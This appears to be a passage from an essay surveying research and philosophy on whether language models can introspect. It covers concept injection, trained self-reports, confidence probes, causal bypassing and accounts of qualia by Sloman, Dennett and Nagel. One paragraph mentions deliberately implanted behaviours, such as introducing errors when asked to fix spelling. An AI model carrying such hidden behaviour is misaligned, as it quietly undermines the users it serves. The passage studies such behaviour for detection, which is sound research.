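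Training may also teach the model to deny having inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from none to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false reports. A low score on a self-report test may therefore reflect a model's habits of speech more than its access to its states.

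The circuit that Macar and colleagues described sorts many different states into one category, "not normal here", which leads to one response. This is a self-state category in the minimal sense, though a broad one, similar to the "not quite normal" category that rats trained on a low dose of morphine may have learned. It is less clear whether the model represents the disturbance as a state of its own. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that a model's internal processing of such signals, and its control over when to report them, support a "functional metacognitive" interpretation. But a burglar alarm with many sensors and a default of "all clear" also processes its signals before it rings, and it does not represent what it detects as a state of its own.

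### Reports of states nobody injected

Injections are an unnatural test, since nothing like them happens in ordinary use. An alternative is to compare a model's reports with how it already behaves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to prompts. They found that each model predicted itself better than another model could, even one trained on the same record of its behaviour. This was early evidence of privileged access, but Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues explain in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that a model could make these predictions by simulating itself. Asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel, it can work out the answer and check the first letter. It can then describe its policy accurately without any access to how it reached the answer.

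To get reports on the reasons for a choice, Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 characters, each with random weights for five features of the options. The training data contained 50 choices for each character and never mentioned the weights. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. If his weights were +80 for ceiling height and −40 for distance from the shops, and we ignore the other three, a condo with 0.9 for height and 0.5 for distance, on scales from 0 to 1, would score 72 − 20 = 52. Another with 0.6 and 0.1 would score 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth would choose the first.

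In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. The reported weights correlated with those the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the models' reports correlated with these same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or worked them out by studying their own choices, because those were in other conversations. After the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters correctly, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

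These results are impressive, but the models might have stored a fact about Macbeth while learning to choose for him. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. The reports also describe a lasting disposition that the models use on behalf of a character, rather than a passing state of their own.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a link between the choices and the reports. They gave Qwen3-32B the same kind of training and tested it along the way. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, the correlation between choices and weights had risen only to 0.92, while the correlation between reports and choices had reached 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report anything. Over that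 period, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put things into words could use this information only once it was in those layers. In a smaller model, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers also made the reports more faithful.

They then trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether their reports were accurate. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is some of the best evidence that a report can have the same cause as the behaviour it describes. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports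 are ungrounded. An accurate model with a low score might have learned the right answers separately.

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied passing states. They had small models hold 40 everyday conversations of ten turns each, and at every turn asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with a probe's reading of the activations just before the question.

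The number the model wrote was nearly useless because it hardly changed. The researchers therefore averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Probabilities of 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 8 give a rating of 7.1, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 7.4, although the model would most likely write "7" in both cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, these finer ratings correlated with the probe's readings, from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the model along each probe's direction also shifted the matching rating as expected.

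The larger Llama 3.1 8B did much better on happiness and interest, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, but the correlation was close to zero for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Poor probes might explain the low correlations. Even the high ones could arise because a cheerful conversation raises both the probe's reading and the model's rating, just as it would lead a reader to give a high rating. The steering results answer this objection, but not the one about "love", since a push towards happiness may make high numbers more likely without the model registering that it is happy. The same doubt applies to the reward and punishment vectors, which also changed how models described themselves.

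### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A report can be accurate and respond to interventions without depending on the state it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, by Morris and Plunkett, calls this causal bypassing. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and the model then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have changed its choices and its self-description separately. In that case, the report would be true because of the training, but if something later made the model cautious, it would still call itself a risk-taker.

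A question-answering agent might defer when two answers are close but say "I'm unsure" when the wording is unfamiliar. As long as close answers and unfamiliar wording occur together, its reports will nearly always match its decisions. Researchers could expose the mismatch by making the two answers closer inside the network without changing the wording. The agent would then defer without saying it was unsure.

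According to Rubin and colleagues, Zilu Tang and colleagues (2026) found that language models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on information that merely accompanies it. Training the models on cases in which researchers had intervened made them rely on that information less. This makes sense because an intervention can separate two signals that normally occur together, and the model is penalized for reporting the wrong one only when they are separated. Rewarding accurate reports in ordinary cases would not determine which signal the model learns to report, just as the monkeys' training did not determine how they should respond to lisuride.

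Other training methods produce useful reports whose causes are uncertain. Anthropic trained a single add-on that leads models to describe behaviours implanted by other training, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling mistakes. The add-on also worked on kinds of behaviour very different from those it was trained on. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than that of the models it was learning to explain, but only while it and those models stayed similar enough during training. Pure imitation seems unlikely to produce that result, so training on somewhat inaccurate explanations can apparently still connect a model's reports to its own behaviour.

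### Access, category and ownership

Access to a state is the easiest of the three to establish. If researchers change a state, leave the text alone and see the report change to match, the state has influenced the report. Concept injection, the altered sentences and the ratings under steering all meet this standard. The trained decision weights come close, since Atkinson and colleagues found shared causes for choices and reports but did not change a temporary state. The tests that small classifiers could pass from the words alone don't meet the standard.

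The evidence for categories is weaker. A category must group varied states, and a system's access to one vector at a time doesn't show that it groups them. The gates in Gemma do group varied states, so "not normal here" is the best-supported category in this research, though its only known use is to answer a question that researchers invented. There is fair evidence that a few small models have graded categories for happiness and interest. A model's ability to name an injected concept is poor evidence of a category, because the injected vector itself makes the model more likely to produce that name.

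No experiment so far shows that a model represents a state as its own, which would require distinguishing it from the same sort of state in someone else or in the text. Qwen often failed to distinguish an injection into itself from one into another model, open models mistook an instruction in the prompt for an injection, and models with vision mistook injected concepts for parts of a picture. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test this distinction, because their models made choices on behalf of Macbeth. The forced-word experiment comes closest, because Claude used its earlier state to decide whether a word was its own. But Claude might only have checked whether "bread" fit the preceding activations, without representing whose they were. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable Claude models, so the failures of open models don't show that stronger models would fail too.

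### An experiment to separate them

One way to separate the three is to give a model a single word for both its own state and another system's, which the pigeon experiment did not do. Suppose a language model and a partner take turns working on long problems. Researchers again start from a direction in the model's activations that makes it abandon its approach. The partner has a dial that reads high when the partner's approach is failing, and the model sees the reading as text. The researchers teach the model an invented word for this condition, using some cases in which they have changed the model's activations and some in which the dial reads high.

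In the test, the researchers independently vary whether the model and its partner are in the condition, so that either, both or neither may be in it. The model's text is the same whether or not they have changed its activations. The model reports whether the word applies to itself and whether it applies to its partner, then selects which of them should take the next problem, which it was not trained to do. Some test cases also involve a new kind of failure. For instance, if the training used approaches that led to two equally good answers, the test would include plans that had reached a dead end.

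The informative trials are those in which only the model's own state has changed:

| What the model has | Applies the word to itself | Applies the word to its partner | Who it chooses for the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | In cases like those in training | Often | No consistent choice |
| A category | In new kinds of failure too | Often | No consistent choice |
| A representation of the state as its own | In new kinds of failure too | Rarely | The partner |

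A model that had learned only to detect a failure would have no basis for identifying which system was failing. The opposite trials, with the dial set high and the activations unchanged, would show whether a model that passed had merely learned to give every difficult problem to its partner.

A model that passed might still have learned two separate habits, one for questions about "you" and another for questions about the dial. The researchers would therefore need to look for a component that encodes whose state it is. If, without that component, the model could still tell that either it or the dial was failing but not which, it would have represented the condition and its owner separately. The researchers would also need to repeat the trials with random vectors of the same size. If the model used the invented word just as often in those trials, it would have learned the word as another version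 of "not normal here", which is less specific than its teachers intended.

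## What science can explain without sharing the concepts

A researcher could work out why a model uses an invented word, when it uses it and what happens next, without being able to apply the word as the model does. Sloman (2003) thinks biologists are often in this position, and in *What kind of virtual machine is capable of human consciousness?* he gives the example of the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found food runs in a straight line across the comb while waggling its body. The angle between this run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is farther away. A biologist can describe the bee's message in English but, according to Sloman, can't express in English what the bee tells the others.

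The description "food 40 degrees to the right of the sun, about a kilometre away" would lead a person to the same flowers, so it carries most of the useful information. But it uses the concepts of degrees and kilometres, which bees presumably lack. Sloman concludes that scientists could fully explain how a creature reflects on its own consciousness without using the creature's concepts. They would still need suitable concepts of their own, and Sloman admits that our concepts for sophisticated information-processing systems are far from complete.

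An explanation of a self-state category should cover why it arose, when it applies and what it causes. This is easy to do for the question-answering agent that loses 3 for a mistake. The category arose because the penalty for a mistake is three times the reward for a right answer, it applies when the chance of being right is below 0.75, and it makes the agent defer. An engineer could know all this and still be unable to recognise the state the way the agent does, just as a biologist who knows the bees' code still needs a protractor to read a dance.

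### The same state under two names

In *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) answer the objection that engineers who explain a category in their own terms have changed the subject. Their answer concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers often define as private, indescribable, directly known and independent of their relations to anything else. Chrisley and Sloman think that nothing has all these properties, but they don't conclude that there are no qualia. People may be talking about something real and describing it wrongly, as the ancients did with gold.

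This reply separates what a term means from what it refers to. Chrisley and Sloman adopt a causal theory of reference, under which "qualia" refers to whatever states of a virtual machine cause and regulate people's use of the word. Scientists can refer to the same states in terms of the machine's architecture. Suppose a planning machine learns to print "zug" when its planner has run for ten seconds without improving the plan. The machine may have no concept of its planner, but its "zug" and the engineer's "stalled planner" refer to the same state. Chrisley and Sloman still hold, as they did in 2003, that the machine's own concept is private, but they deny that the state it refers to is private.

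The reply is harder to apply when several states cause the same report. An agent might print "unsure" both when its two best answers are close and when a question's wording is unfamiliar. Chrisley and Sloman accept that a word doesn't refer to just anything that causes its use. Something caused people to talk about witches and phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought burning things released), but neither exists. The causes must be "sufficiently unified" to count as one thing, and Chrisley and Sloman say only empirical research can show whether the causes of talk about qualia meet this condition.

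One reasonable test is whether the states share effects besides the agent's use of the word. If close answers and unfamiliar wording both make the agent recheck its work and choose easier questions, "unsure" probably refers to a condition that both produce. If the states have nothing in common except the word, "unsure" is more like "jade", which people used for two minerals long before anyone could tell them apart. A scientist could then explain every use of "unsure", but no single scientific term would refer to the same thing as "unsure".

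Even when a report's causes converge on one mechanism, the report could refer to more than one of them. When Gemma reports an injection, many different disturbances have acted on a small set of gates, which then allow the answer "yes". The report could refer to the disturbance or to the change in the gates, since both help cause it. An engineer can describe the whole causal chain, but anyone who claims that two terms refer to the same state has to specify which part of the chain they mean.

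In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason to doubt that the gold example applies to the mind. He imagines a Martian scientist who can't see but could still understand lightning, because lightning is separate from how it looks to people. An experience isn't separate in this way from how it seems to the person having it, so a description that leaves out the person's viewpoint may leave out the experience itself. This is a serious objection to a theory of pain but a much weaker one to a theory of stalled planners, because a planner can stall whether or not stalling feels like anything.

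### Reports as evidence of how things seem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to study experience without deciding whether people describe it correctly. In *heterophenomenology*, or the phenomenology of someone else, researchers interpret a person's utterances as statements and list the beliefs they express. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) gives subjects complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is actually happening inside them. For example, if a subject said that the building was on fire, a researcher strictly following the method would record that the subject believes the building is on fire.

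Research on mental images is an example of this method. Shepard and Metzler asked people to judge whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they did this by turning one object around in their imagination. They took longer when the angle between the drawings was larger, as if they were turning the object at about 60 degrees a second. This supported what people said, but other psychologists proposed different explanations for the timing, and the argument continued for decades. Dennett's point is that nobody thought the reports alone settled the question.

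Some critics say a science of consciousness should start from experiences, not from beliefs about them. Dennett replies that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, they know no more about them than an observer does. If they believe in experiences they don't have, science has to explain the beliefs. David Chalmers prefers to trust reports unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. With language models there usually is such a reason, because they learned to describe inner states from human writing. In practice, then, both philosophers would want independent evidence.

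Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, applied something close to Dennett's method to machines. They put over a hundred questions on whether people and models are conscious or have experiences to models from three families, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters and the largest with 120 billion. The models consistently attributed consciousness to people and denied having it themselves. Kaiser and Enderby then used classifiers trained to detect what a model believes, as opposed to what it says, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. The models may believe they aren't sentient, or they may have learned an answer without having a belief either way.

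Dennett's method would succeed for a machine if it produced a stable list of the machine's beliefs about itself and explained why the machine has each one. If a model often reports that it is stuck, "it learned to write this after three error messages" could explain the report as well as "its planner had stalled". However, the list may be hard to draw up. When Šekrst asked a small model trained as an assistant to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day, although it could write as an AI when asked to play one. The diary would not be enough for a researcher to conclude that the model believed it had lived that day.

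### Describing a state to those who can't have it

Nagel wanted a science that described experiences themselves, and his 1974 paper ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe at least part of an experience to beings who could never have it. A blind person learns little from hearing that red is like the sound of a trumpet, but might learn more from a description of how visual experience is structured. Nagel expected such descriptions to reach a limit eventually. In a later commentary, *Objective bat phenomenology*, he says that discoveries about bats' experiences since 1974 are exactly what he had in mind. Lee develops the idea in *Objective Phenomenology*, arguing that facts about how experiences are structured are objective, so people can understand them without having had the experiences.

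Researchers could describe the structure of a machine's states whether or not the machine has experiences. In the planning machine's three-unit classifier, for instance, the last two units are about 0.22 apart, and the first and last are 0.51 apart. Someone who knew only these distances could predict that small errors in the machine's readings would make it confuse "bogged down", the last unit's category, with the middle category far more often than with the first. That would be the sort of success Nagel wanted, if the machine's states involved experience at all.

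But structure alone doesn't identify the states, since the matching classifier for battery temperature and memory use had the same structure. Outsiders also need to know what causes each state and what it does. Sloman wants to go beyond Dennett's method by studying how systems are designed, because knowing how a system could work lets researchers ask better questions about how things seem to it. With machines, researchers can often examine the design directly.

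### A dispute that evidence can't settle

It may be impossible, even in principle, to settle whether two systems have the same private concept. Chrisley and Sloman say that identical twins can't share one. The philosopher Pete Mandik objects that exact physical and experiential duplicates could each know what it is like to be the other, even though they are different individuals. Chrisley and Sloman answer that, in one sense, the duplicates couldn't know this.

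This disagreement is about what counts as a translation. Gilbert Harman, whose view Chrisley and Sloman compare with their own, thinks that we understand another creature's experience by finding the experience of ours that works in the same way. By that standard, the twins understand each other perfectly. Chrisley and Sloman also recognise a stricter standard, which requires a translation to use the same concept. By this stricter standard, nobody knows what it is like to be anybody else. Both sides would predict the same behaviour from the twins and find the same activity inside them, so the lack of a strict translation does not weaken an explanation of why a category arose, when it applies or what it causes.

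### When several explanations fit

More troublingly for scientists, several explanations of the same network could all pass their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Of the several ways to compute XOR, one checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

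| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside a network does not always show which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues studied a network with only six hidden units and two candidate methods for computing XOR, which always give the same answer but take different steps. For each method, they looked for places in the network where changing the activations altered the output just as the method predicted. Both methods passed this test, and together they fitted the network perfectly in 159 ways. The researchers also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

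Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

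An explanation meant only to predict and control a network may not need to share the network's concepts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe a pendulum in different terms but predict the same motion. But rival explanations of a network can predict different behaviour in new cases, as with the agents that deferred on close answers and on unfamiliar wording.

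*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of this trouble. In *underspecification*, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and researchers can respond by restricting the kinds of explanation they allow. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions. For example, an agent might have one mechanism that detects close answers and another that detects unfamiliar wording, either of which makes it defer. On a question that triggers both, the agent would still defer if only one were disabled, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The researcher would have to disable both together to discover the mistake.

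The paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some were bound to give positive results by chance. Analyses of neural networks can produce similar results. For example, a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a language model with random weights. The paper therefore recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network to see how much of the result remains. This removes some false discoveries, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network.

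### Costs, missing words and altered reports

Other limits are practical, and better tools or more money could reduce them. Chrisley and Sloman point out that no one, not even the programmers, can access some states of a running program until someone builds a debugging tool, and that using the tool may alter those states. Even in the XOR study, the larger searches left many possibilities uncounted because there were too many to check.

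Measuring whether a system is likely to fail can also be expensive. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated how often several models would solve each of a large set of problems. They collected 50 answers per problem from the smaller models but only five from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, because of the cost. With five answers, the measured success rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so a problem the model usually solves may be hard to distinguish from one it always solves.

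Researchers may also have no word for what they find, but they can still list examples and effects. A different problem is that training can alter models' reports about themselves, and collecting more of those reports doesn't help. Šekrst found that training on example dialogues made the models talk about themselves as AI by default, and that training on preferred answers then suppressed their remaining claims to be conscious. Šekrst could trace this only because the developers had released copies of the models from each stage. Most commercial developers don't release such copies, so for their models this limit depends more on the company's decision than on the science.

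### Testing one claim

If researchers claim that a language model has a category for being likely to fail, they would need different evidence to establish each of three things: which cases the category covers, what role it plays in the model, and whether it matches a human concept.

| What they want to establish | Evidence that would establish it | Can they get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The state occurs before many kinds of failure, including on new material, and predicts failure better than the question's wording does | Yes, and they have some of it for maths and coding |
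| Role | Changing the state, with the question fixed, changes whether the model answers, checks its work or asks for help | Yes, with strong evidence for declining to answer |
| Same extension and role as a human concept | People and the model each apply it to their own likely failures, with similar effects | Yes, for a stated level of detail |
| The very same private concept | An agreed account of what would make two such concepts the same | Not from any experiment |

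Lugoloobi and colleagues provide evidence about extension. They trained probes on models' activations from just before the models began to answer, using about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition. The probes' predictions correlated with each model's own success rate at 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for a method that used only the words in the problem. Other probes predicted how hard students had found the problems, with much higher correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

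If a researcher had trained a probe on the students' results and called its output "likely to fail", the probe would have identified a different category, problems that students find hard. It would resemble the reporter that learns to imitate human judgement. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45, presumably because the model was solving more of the problems that students find hard. The model's own success also became harder to predict, perhaps because more depended on reasoning that it hadn't yet done. These results don't show that the models use the information.

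Evidence about the role an internal state plays requires an intervention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. They built a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B from 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector couldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. The model declined less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

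One weakness is that the researchers measured confidence for this purpose as the gap between the model's best answer and the option of declining. The vector may therefore partly encode a readiness to decline, which would make its effect less surprising. However, in another test, the researchers told several models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level. The models used their confidence to follow the new rule, which suggests that they represent confidence separately from the decision it leads to.

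The confidence a language model reports may not be an estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In nearly every test, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the models had given to their answers showed no consistent gap of this kind. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that those probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

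In the two Gemma models that Kumaran examined internally, the direction for the coming decision was almost at right angles to the direction for being correct. On the causal theory of reference, "I'm confident" would then refer mainly to a readiness to stand by the answer. That is closer to whether answering was worthwhile, which is what the question-answering agent learned to detect from reward. A researcher who took low ratings to mean "likely to fail" could have correctly found a self-state category but misnamed it.

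"Likely to fail" applies to different problems for different people. A model and a student can both use the concept correctly and still classify every problem differently, just as a tall person and a child differ about what is within reach. So finding different problems difficult doesn't show that they have different concepts. To compare the concepts, researchers should check whether the model's category relates to the model's failures in the same way that the student's relates to the student's. People can also use the concept to predict that someone else will fail. To test whether a model's category extends to others in this way, researchers could ask the model to predict another model's mistakes and see whether it uses any of the same activations as when it predicts its own.
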